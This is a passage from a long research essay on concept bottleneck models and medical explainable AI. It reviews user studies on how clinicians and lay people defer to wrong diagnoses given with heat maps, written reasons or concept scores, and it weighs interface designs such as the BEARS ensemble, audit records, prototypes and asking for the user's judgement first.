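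People can also help once a suspicious concept is on the list. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) relies on users to mark a model's spurious concepts. Furby and colleagues cite earlier work in which people chose concepts to remove from a model after the correlations in its data had changed. Removing the concepts people chose worked better than removing random ones and almost as well as further training.

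In all these cases, the shortcut appears under its own name or in recognisable images. Most doctors would object if a skin-cancer system listed "ruler" among its reasons. A degenerate concept is harder to detect because the ruler's influence appears as "irregular border", a reason doctors would want to see. Even a doctor who had been warned about rulers would find nothing suspicious in the list.

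### Visible errors and hidden ones

A visibly wrong concept can make people reject a correct diagnosis or label. Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in the sparrow study, using only photographs that the CBM had labelled correctly. Each photograph had zero to two wrong boxes, and the researchers checked whether people became less likely to follow the label as the number of errors rose.

Among people with fixed boxes, each wrong box multiplied the odds of following the right label by an estimated 0.72. By that estimate, someone who would otherwise follow it 90% of the time would do so about 87% of the time with one wrong box and 82% with two. The 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the true effect could be a large decrease, no change or an increase. For people who could click on the boxes, the estimate was slightly above 1 (the paper gives both 1.12 and 1.21). Only the difference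 between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042).

One explanation is that people who can correct an error see that the label stays the same and keep trusting the label, while people who can't correct it have no way to assess the mistake. But the analysis was exploratory, and Bogani and colleagues did not systematically vary the number of wrong boxes, so photographs with more errors may have differed in other ways.

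The questionnaires provided similar tentative evidence. In both studies, people who had clicked on boxes were less inclined than the label-only group to say that the system could outperform a novice. They may have lost respect for it after noticing its mistakes, or clicked because they were already sceptical. The groups did not differ on the other seven questions or on the overall trust score.

Rejecting a correct label because of a wrong box is an understandable mistake, since users had no way of knowing that the sparrow model was right about the species more often than about the concepts.

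A plausible degenerate concept causes the opposite problem by giving the doctor in the ruler case no reason to lower her trust. She may also look less closely. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 17 points when they agreed with the system and its explanation, and 23 when they disagreed. Chanda and colleagues suggest that agreement reassures doctors and reduces the need for further examination. This saves time when the system is sound, but it also means that doctors give a wrong concept the least attention when it accompanies a diagnosis they already favour.

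None of these experiments varied what the concept scores measured while keeping label accuracy and explanation plausibility the same. Furby and colleagues' two Blackjack models differed in both label accuracy and concept accuracy. The wrong boxes in the sparrow study were visible errors. Adebayo and colleagues did vary whether a model used a shortcut, but the concept scores they showed could reveal the shortcut by name. Chanda and colleagues' two dermatology studies each used a single system.

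Users will respond in the same way to a sound border detector and a ruler detector as long as the two give the same output. How users respond once the outputs differ is an open question. An experimenter could give one group the sound system and another the faulty one, first on photographs in which rulers and irregular borders always appear together, then on photographs that show one without the other. On the second set, the faulty system would start to report irregular borders on smooth moles photographed with rulers and misdiagnose them. The sound system would make as many wrong diagnoses, but its concepts would be accurate.

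Comparing the groups would show whether people notice the false borders, how many they need to see before they stop following the diagnosis, and whether a long run of confirmed concepts makes them slower to react. Some participants could also get a tool for covering parts of the photograph. Unlike a slider, which replaces the border score, this tool would let them see whether the score changes when they cover the ruler.

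## Medical experiments with heat maps, written reasons and biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built a hidden fault into a model to test whether clinicians could catch it. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

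Each clinician judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age from the X-ray, then presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model, which tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. These predictions had the same fault as the "irregular border" score in the ruler case.

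About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, for the pneumonia model and body fat for the heart failure model. These clinicians could therefore see evidence of the fault, which is not visible in the ruler case. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

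| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who had heat maps did 2.3 points better than those without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, clinicians with heat maps would still have done about four points worse because of the biased model.

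A hospital can also use these figures to estimate how much bias it could tolerate. Suppose a system works like the standard model for some patients and like the biased model for the rest. Without heat maps, it would lower overall accuracy if the bias affected more than about one patient in five (2.9/14.2). With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three (4.4/13.5).

US regulators had called for explanations so that clinicians could review a model's reasoning and catch its mistakes. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A heat map shows where the model found something but not what it found. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a collarbone has to work out that the model may be measuring bone density, that bone density reflects age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Even then, the patient might have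 pneumonia, because a model can reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason.

A concept explanation that listed "low bone density" would have saved the doctor most of those steps. But if the model had used a degenerate concept, the screen would have shown something like "cloudy lung", and the doctor would have had less reason to be suspicious than with the heat map.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a similar failure in psychiatry, where explanations did not protect users of a medication tool from intentionally poor recommendations.

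### Reasons written for another model's diagnosis

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that had no connection to how the AI reached its diagnosis. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training each decided whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus. An image classifier diagnosed each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that everyone saw ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones.

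Every participant saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons. To get the written reasons, the researchers gave the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, to OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V and asked it to write an explanation. Any match between these reasons and what the classifier had used was a coincidence.

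In the ruler case, GPT-4V could cite the ragged border in support of "melanoma" although the classifier had responded to the ruler.

The table shows how each kind of support changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, from the 69.7% they achieved unaided.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
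| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as would happen if people were deferring to it. Compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence, adding written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the diagnosis was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Written reasons would therefore lower overall accuracy if the classifier were right less than about 58% of the time.

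The additional harm from written reasons was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The preprint's two main figures stayed about the same in the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's summary of that article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives them as about 13% and 21%.

The reasons cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see more often than signs that were absent altogether, which they rarely mentioned. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that the mole's two halves did not match. Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so a reader who looks for a mismatch will probably find one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" can lead people to reinterpret an ambiguous image to fit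 the diagnosis.

Checking the explanation against the mole is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because when a concept has no sharp boundary, the explanation can influence what the person checking sees.

Lay people were also poor judges of the quality of written explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people did about 12 points better with written reasons than with heat maps, and 9 points better than with similar images. When the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

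The prompt may have contributed to this effect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made GPT-4V sound more confident. They used the first explanation generated each time, without revising it. With a more cautious prompt, the explanations might have misled fewer people.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians received the same four kinds of support for a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses instead of choosing from two options. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Its wrong diagnoses had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise.

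But the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If a physician would have been wrong anyway, adopting the AI's wrong diagnosis doesn't lower her accuracy, even though she has followed bad advice. Lay people started at 69.7%, so they often gave up a right answer when they followed wrong advice.

The physicians also seem to have rejected a lot of correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. Had they always put the AI's diagnosis first, their first diagnosis would have been right about 79% of the time. Low deference to the AI could explain why they both resisted its errors and rejected its good advice, even if they had no special ability to tell the two apart.

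Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They classed participants who answered correctly only when the AI was right as "deferential". The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0).

This measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. Each participant saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses on average. A physician with an 11.5% chance of recognising each condition would miss all of them 69% to 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential, even if she never looked at the AI's advice. Students who knew less would count as deferential more often. The difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that expertise protects people.

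The physicians' accuracy rose most when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence and least when they saw written reasons, but the difference of 8.1 points could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Written reasons did appear to make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, and the advantage over other explanations persisted when the AI was wrong. Physicians who know when to doubt their diagnosis can order a test or ask a colleague, although the experiment did not allow either.

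### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Kayser and colleagues name the four combinations of right or wrong advice with a good or poor explanation. When the advice is wrong, they call a poor explanation revealing, because it may expose the error, and a good one misleading. When the advice is right, they call a poor explanation confusing and a good one convincing.

The faulty border score can produce all four. Suppose a ruler lies beside every mole and the system always reports "melanoma, because of an irregular border".

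| What the patient has | The border is ragged | The border is smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | convincing | confusing |
| Harmless mole | misleading | revealing |

The system computes the same thing in each case. A doctor can notice the false border only in the right-hand column. If she rejects the diagnosis because of it, she will be right about the harmless mole and wrong about the melanoma.

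To study these combinations, Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students read 80 chest X-rays each. All had some training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Each participant read 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

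Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers split the explanations at the middle of the ratings, so "good" and "poor" are relative to the other explanations. The wrong suggestion of bleeding into the air sacs, mentioned earlier, was a misleading case, and the correct suggestion of aspiration was a confusing one.

When the advice was wrong and the explanation good, people with written explanations were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than people with no explanation. Across all wrong suggestions, accuracy with written explanations was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. In confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation poor, accuracy with written explanations was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps, because people tended to agree with the text anyway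 and so accepted more of the right suggestions. These gains and losses cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support.

People responded more to the quality of heat maps. When a map's quality did not match the correctness of the advice, they were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. Text and heat maps together gave the best results when their quality matched the correctness of the advice, with a gain of 4.3 or 6.3 points over no explanation (the paper gives both figures). When the quality did not match, the combination seemed to do harm, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

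A heat map could help expose a degenerate concept if it highlighted the ruler while the text mentioned the border. But the doctor would need to notice the conflict, and the heat map would need to be reliable. The false alarms about rulers described earlier suggest that it may not be.

Participants' impressions would have been a poor guide for choosing a format. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heat maps last. They also judged the model with heat maps 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made both sets of suggestions. Because the researchers made many comparisons, the individual differences are less certain than the overall pattern.

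Wrong advice usually came with a worse explanation, so the correctness of an explanation is, on average, a useful clue to whether the advice is right. But when wrong advice comes with a correct explanation, a doctor who carefully confirms each statement has more reason to accept the error.

### Step-by-step reasons that raised accuracy

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, to type diagnoses for 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

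The table's second column shows how often the first diagnosis on each of GPT-4's lists was right. The third shows the radiologists' gain over those who worked alone. The last two show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where there are two figures, the first is for correct explanations and the second for incorrect ones.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Gain (points) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
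|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 | 90.8% / 94.0% | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasons produced a statistically significant gain (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Radiologists who received them also scored 7.2 points higher than those who received brief answers (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

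Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the brief answer does not, because radiologists overrode about 70% of wrong diagnoses given with step-by-step reasons and between 69% and 75% of those given as brief answers. Step-by-step reasons did improve their use of correct advice, especially when the explanation contained mistakes.

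These rates are also based on few errors. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and on five when it gave brief answers, and the two sets of errors differed. The brief answers often contained a sentence or two of reasoning, so the experiment mostly compared long explanations with short ones rather than with none.

Asking for step-by-step reasons changed the diagnoses, which is the larger difficulty. In one case, a woman had a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. When asked for step-by-step reasons, the model correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye. When asked for a list of five diagnoses, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma.

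Across the 20 cases, the step-by-step explanations included one more correct diagnosis than the brief answers. Each case is worth 5 points, and the radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the extra diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. It would account for less if some radiologists would have diagnosed that case correctly despite wrong advice.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasons than with brief answers (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with brief answers, and the difference was not significant. The researchers note that the second analysis discards the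 cases in which AI support mattered most. The advantage also shrank to about 2.5 points after they adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts. That adjustment may remove part of the real benefit, since reasons could help by making people spend longer on a case.

Step-by-step reasons may therefore have helped, but by an uncertain amount. A hospital that wants more accurate decisions may not care whether the benefit comes from better diagnoses or better explanations. The difference matters for deciding how far to trust an explanation, because a better diagnosis would help even if the reasons given with it were meaningless.

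Responses to the list show that experience alone does not protect doctors from bad advice. The radiologists who received it had the same profession and the same cases, yet they usually followed its first diagnosis when that was wrong. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for other possibilities because a list of five seems complete, but this would not explain why they overlooked the second entry.

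### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much accuracy people could lose. The last column of the table shows the change in accuracy with wrong or biased advice.

| Participants and task | Accuracy without AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, melanoma or nevus | 69.7% | −14.6 to −21.1 |
| Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | 73.0% | −9.1 to −11.3 |
| Primary care physicians, skin diseases | 11.5% | almost none |

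The hospital clinicians lost about ten points even though they knew far more about their task than the primary care physicians knew about theirs, so medical expertise was not enough to protect them. The physicians' apparent immunity is easier to explain by their low starting point. Poor advice can still affect such physicians, since in an experiment by Groh and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, a system that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin.

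Expertise probably still matters, but for a narrower reason. Lead author Orson Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. If he is right, the ability to judge the particular case without help protects people, and a senior doctor facing an unfamiliar disease would be almost as vulnerable as a lay person. None of the experiments measured whether participants had a diagnosis in mind, although in the study by Xu and colleagues more people tended to defer to the AI when they saw its answer first.

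The kind of error also matters. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, every wrong diagnosis given with step-by-step reasons came with an explanation that contained mistakes, so an experienced radiologist always had mistakes to catch. Kayser and colleagues would class all these explanations as potentially revealing rather than misleading. In their own experiment, the harm from text was clearest when the explanation was largely correct and contained few mistakes for the reader to catch.

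The tasks also differed in how people could check the explanations. Spitzer and colleagues' written cases stated many of the important findings, such as masses in the liver, and GPT-4's reasons connected these findings to a disease. A radiologist could confirm the findings in the text and judge whether the connection made sense. Lay people could look for an asymmetrical mole but could not tell how much asymmetry suggests cancer. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had to infer what a highlighted region meant, which requires knowing how models fail as well as knowing about lungs.

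In Chanda and colleagues' eye-tracking study, dermatologists gained only 2.8 points with concept explanations, even though the explanations used their own professional terms, which made the task easier.

Some explanations seem to have little effect on how much people rely on an AI. In the prescribing experiment mentioned above, adding explanations to the AI's suggestions did not significantly increase doctors' adherence to them. The suggestions alone may already have persuaded most of the doctors they could persuade, and several participants found the listed reasons physiologically implausible. In a study by Nicolson, explanations raised the confidence of ten sonographers but did not significantly change their reliance on the AI. With so few participants, a sizeable change could have gone undetected.

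Heat maps, similar images and written reasons also differ from a list of concept scores, so the results do not transfer directly to CBMs. The written reasons are the closest match because they name signs that a reader can look for. The results from lay participants are a reason for caution about systems that add such names after making a prediction, but they do not show what would happen if the same words came from an accurate border detector.

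### Simulated cases and live care

Participants in all of these experiments judged photographs, X-rays or written cases, many from real patients, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Xu and colleagues gave physicians no medical histories, and the physicians could not examine the patients. Kayser and colleagues offered double pay to the top fifth of participants to keep them careful through 80 X-rays. They say that their study could not reproduce the conditions in which clinicians work. Spitzer and colleagues leave field experiments to future research.

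Live care could reduce overreliance or increase it. Doctors can order further tests, and knowing that a mistake may harm someone should make them more careful. But they also work under time pressure, and explanations take time to read. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, people spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and about 43 seconds with a written one. Over months of use, doctors might learn where a system fails, or they might stop checking it. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to tell.

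Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for all studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found 51 and describe the evidence as methodologically fragile. In several of the studies, concept-based and example-based explanations were associated with both better decisions and better ratings, while heat maps and similar methods more often improved only clinicians' impressions. None of the review's four categories of study design is a randomised trial, so it contains no sign of a trial in live care that randomly assigned doctors to see explanations or not. The review also reports that real clinics still make limited use of explainable AI.

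Such a trial would have to be large, because overreliance can be measured only in cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose doctors follow 30% of wrong advice without explanations and 36.5% with them, a difference as large as the extra loss that written reasons caused among lay people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference at a 5% significance level, each group would need about 820 wrong pieces of advice. If the AI were right 80% of the time, each group would need about 4,100 cases, and more if each doctor judged many of them. The researchers would also need to establish each patient's diagnosis independently of the AI, for example by biopsy, which doctors do not normally perform on moles they consider harmless.

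## How an interface could signal that a concept is unreliable

Hospitals and developers can't wait for a trial of that size before they decide what to show beside a concept that may be wrong. The table lists the main options. Researchers have tested some of them on people, but mostly with other kinds of AI advice.

| Design | Fault it can reveal | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown for each concept | a meaning that the training labels left open | data sets only |
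| Audit record beside each concept | poor results on similar cases | none, a proposal |
| Example images for each concept | a concept tied to the wrong kind of image | data sets only |
| User's judgement first | advice that conflicts with the user's own view | users, no clear effect on final accuracy |
| Other ways of making users think | errors visible on a closer look | users, mixed results |
| Second opinion from a person | errors that another expert would catch | none, a proposal |
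| Prediction without reasons | none, but it removes misleading reasons | users, mixed results |

### Showing doubt about a concept

Displaying a single model's confidence in each concept would rarely help users spot unreliable ones, because a network that has learned a reasoning shortcut usually assigns its concepts high confidence. If the self-driving car gets every label right by reporting pedestrians as red lights, training does nothing to lower its confidence, and the passenger might see "red light: 99%" for a pedestrian.

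Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, proposed combining several networks that predict the labels equally well but disagree about the concepts. Their method, BEARS, has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the labels and the rule, as usual.
2. Train a second network to predict the labels just as well while reporting different concepts from the first.
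3. Add more networks in the same way, rewarding each one for differing from the group's average.
4. For a new image, average the concept probabilities of all the networks.

In symbols, network number t maximises

L(pₜ, D, K) + γ₁ · KL(pₜ(C | x) ‖ p̄(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(pₜ(C | x)),

where p̄ is the average of networks 1 to t. The first term is the usual score for predicting the labels. The second grows as the network's concepts move away from the average, and the third rewards uncertainty. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

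Suppose one network reports every stop situation as a red light alone, and another reports each as a pedestrian alone. Both make the car stop whenever it should, so their average does too. But the average gives each concept only 50%, which signals to the passenger that the car can't distinguish the two. On a clear road, both networks correctly report that neither is present, and the average remains confident.

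A single network usually can't represent this kind of doubt, because most networks score each concept independently. The survey by Marconato and colleagues demonstrates the problem with a digit task, and the same arithmetic applies to the car. If one network independently gave a red light and a pedestrian 50% each, it would give a 25% probability to neither being present, and so to "go" with someone in the road. Averaging avoids this, because neither of the two networks ever predicts a clear road when the car should stop. Showing two separate percentages would hide the fact that at least one of the concepts is present, so a better display would read "red light or pedestrian, unclear which".

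To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The table gives the results for DeepProbLog. MNIST-Half is a digit-addition task in which the training sums determine the meaning of 0 but leave the other digits ambiguous. BDD-OIA consists of real driving scenes.

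| What the confidence refers to | Single model | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, labels | 2% | 9% |
| MNIST-Half, concepts | 69% | 37% |
| MNIST-Half, labels for new kinds of pairs | 92% | 39% |
| MNIST-Half, concepts for new kinds of pairs | 87% | 38% |
| BDD-OIA, all concepts jointly | 84% | 58% |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for driving on or stopping | 75% | 14% |

The single model's confidence in its labels was off by only two points, so that figure would not have shown a user that the concepts were wrong. BEARS reduced the error in concept confidence by almost half and had low confidence in every digit except 0, as it should have. The remaining gap of 37 points is still too large for a user to take a displayed percentage literally.

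Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can be uninformative. Averaging all 27 maps from the driving example would give a red light a probability of 67% in every stop situation. If the three stop situations are equally common, this is perfectly calibrated, because two of them include a red light. But the passenger would see 67% whether or not the light was red, and so would learn only that the car had stopped.

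Such a group of networks, called an ensemble, gives no warning if all its members make the same mistake. A standard ensemble, which varies its members without regard to the rule, reduced the concept error on MNIST-Half only from 69% to 64%. BEARS does better because it pushes its members towards different concepts, but it looks for disagreement on the training images. In the ruler case, rulers and ragged borders appear together in those images, so a ruler detector and a border detector give the same answers there. If ordinary training led to a ruler detector nine times in ten, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five independently trained networks all detected rulers. All five would then report an irregular border on a smooth mole beside a ruler. The survey warns that agreement between models doesn't prove that their concepts are right.

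BEARS may be more useful to developers than to users, because it shows them which concepts to label. On a task with coloured shapes, the researchers requested concept labels for the objects the ensemble was least certain about. After 50 requests, concept accuracy was above 90%, compared with around 75% when they chose objects at random or by a single model's uncertainty. Training takes longer with each added network, though five to ten were enough in these experiments. A newer method described in the survey, NeSyDM, needs only one network and is at least as well calibrated. Neither method removes the shortcuts, and the experiments with BEARS did not test whether people respond sensibly to the uncertainty.

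### An audit record beside each concept

A model's confidence comes from the model itself, whereas an audit record would come from cases that someone has checked. Here is a sketch of such a record for two of the concepts in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model:

| Line in the record | White throat | Striped chest |
|---|---|---|
| When the box is lit | right in 23 of 28 cases (82%) | right in 29 of 54 cases (54%) |
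| When the box is unlit | right in 24 of 31 cases (77%) | right in 4 of 5 cases (80%) |
| Birds annotated with the feature | 30 of 59 (51%) | 30 of 59 (51%) |
| Population | two sparrow species, annotated by species | two sparrow species, annotated by species |
| Test with the body part covered | not done | not done |
| Appearance of a lit box | normal | grey |

The line on population lets users judge whether the figures apply to the case in front of them. In a hospital, it would list the clinic, the type of camera and the range of patients.

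The software could decide how to display a lit box by fixed rules:

- Show it normally if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its precision is above the share of cases that have the concept.
- Otherwise grey it out, with a note on whether it failed the check or has had too few checks.
- Grey it out if the new case comes from outside the audited population.
- Remove the concept's name if tests with edited images show that the score depends on something else, however often it agrees with the labels.

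Under the first rule, three of the six sparrow boxes would appear normally and the other three would be grey. White throat and solid belly pass easily, with white throat's interval starting at about 63%. Buff breast only just passes, because its interval starts at about 50% and the share is 49%.

Greying out a box is safer than hiding it, because the label predictor still uses the concept's score. If the screen left out three of the sparrow model's six concepts, users would think the other three alone explained the label. A concept that has failed badly should be removed from the model as well, which means retraining the label predictor and auditing it again.

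The record would also have to use the definition that the auditors tested. For example, a record for brown crowns would be useless beside the sparrow model's "crested head" box. If the audit took place in the clinic that habitually photographs lesions with a ruler, users would have reason to doubt "irregular border" only if the record described the population audited or included a test with the ruler covered.

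None of the user studies described so far showed people a concept's track record, and the closest evidence is discouraging. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, clinicians trusted the system about equally whether it described its evidence as strong or weak. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, explaining why the model was uncertain did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. A grey box labelled "right in half of the cases checked" is blunter than either of those signals, but it is unknown whether people would act on it.

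### Examples and other evidence that users can inspect

A percentage shows how often a concept is right but not what the model bases it on. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, built a type of CBM that shows this with pictures. The model cuts an image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait, and compares each part with learned examples called prototypes, which each have a picture and a list of concepts. Each part then gets the concepts of the prototype it most resembles. "Red" therefore means "looks like picture 1 or picture 2", and anyone can look at those pictures to see what the model counts as red.

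To stop a prototype from carrying information that its picture doesn't show, the model turns each prototype into a picture and computes the prototype's internal description from that picture alone. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the most similar real image part, so that people don't have to interpret blurred artificial pictures. The label predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts, which prevents the kind of leakage in which a concept score of 0.6 means "cat" and 0.9 means "dog".

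On birds, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary CBM for both concepts (90.0% against 89.9%) and species (63.4% against 63.6%). On faces, it was slightly less accurate for concepts (78.5% against 81.3%). The researchers also trained it on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels, which made some prototypes wrong, such as a picture of one digit listed as another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their lists raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An expert could do this once, before anyone uses the model, so doctors would not need to repeat the check for every patient.

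If the model cuts out the mole and ignores the rest of the photograph, a ruler beside the mole cannot affect the score. The bird photographs lacked this protection because the model treated each whole photograph as one part. A prototype for "striped chest" would therefore show an entire sparrow, and the model could score the concept by recognising the species.

The pictures also don't show which similarities count. Suppose the prototype for "irregular border" is a large, ragged mole. A neural network still scores how closely a new mole resembles it, and a doctor can't tell whether the network is matching the border or the size. To find out, she would need to see how the model classifies large smooth moles and small ragged ones. More prototypes make the model more accurate but give people more to check, as Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests of the model did not involve users.

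Users may also take a resemblance as confirmation. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, lay people saw similar images that all had the diagnosis the AI had chosen, and these images did not protect them from wrong diagnoses. An interface could reduce this risk by showing the closest examples with the concept next to the closest ones without it, though this too needs testing.

Pairing the text with a heat map is another option, but the mixed results in Kayser and colleagues' study make it an uncertain safeguard.

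People are more likely to use any kind of evidence if it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people opened at least one of the sources linked in an AI answer only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, the documents were in the same window, and more than half of participants in every group opened all of them. The tasks differed, so placement may not explain the whole gap. Still, a doctor is more likely to look at an example mole shown beside the concept than one in a separate manual.

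### Changing the order of work

An interface can ask for the user's judgement before showing the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to diagnose each case before or after seeing the AI's answer. Those who saw the AI's answer first then reconsidered the case with it hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

Among the primary care physicians who received written reasons, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. After the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics, the difference was about 12 points and not significant, with a 95% interval from 4 points lower to 29 points higher. Among lay people, the average difference was 8.4 points, and it was not significant after adjustment either.

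Final accuracy hardly depended on whether people made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's advice. Physicians who diagnosed first were 2.0 points less accurate (interval from 9.1 lower to 5.0 higher), and lay people were 0.5 points more accurate. Xu and colleagues also report that people did worse on wrong advice when the AI came first. If so, they must have done better on right advice, since overall accuracy was similar. The researchers nevertheless call their findings clear evidence for asking clinicians first.

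Recording a doctor's judgement before showing the AI's answer has other benefits. The hospital could use these records to measure whether the system improves doctors' decisions or merely changes them. A first judgement can also expose a fault if it conflicts with the AI's. A doctor who has written "harmless, smooth border" will notice when the screen shows an irregular border. But if she has already decided that a ragged mole is a melanoma, the ruler detector's output will match her judgement and won't expose the fault.

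Zewe's report on the study describes a suggested workflow in which the user gives a diagnosis first and the AI then points out other conditions to consider, instead of defending a single answer.

Asking for a judgement first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface so that people have to think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing explanations alone. They most helped people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

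Later results have been less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was greatest among people with a low need for cognition. In another experiment it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when shown no explanation, and least when shown the complete solution. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check.

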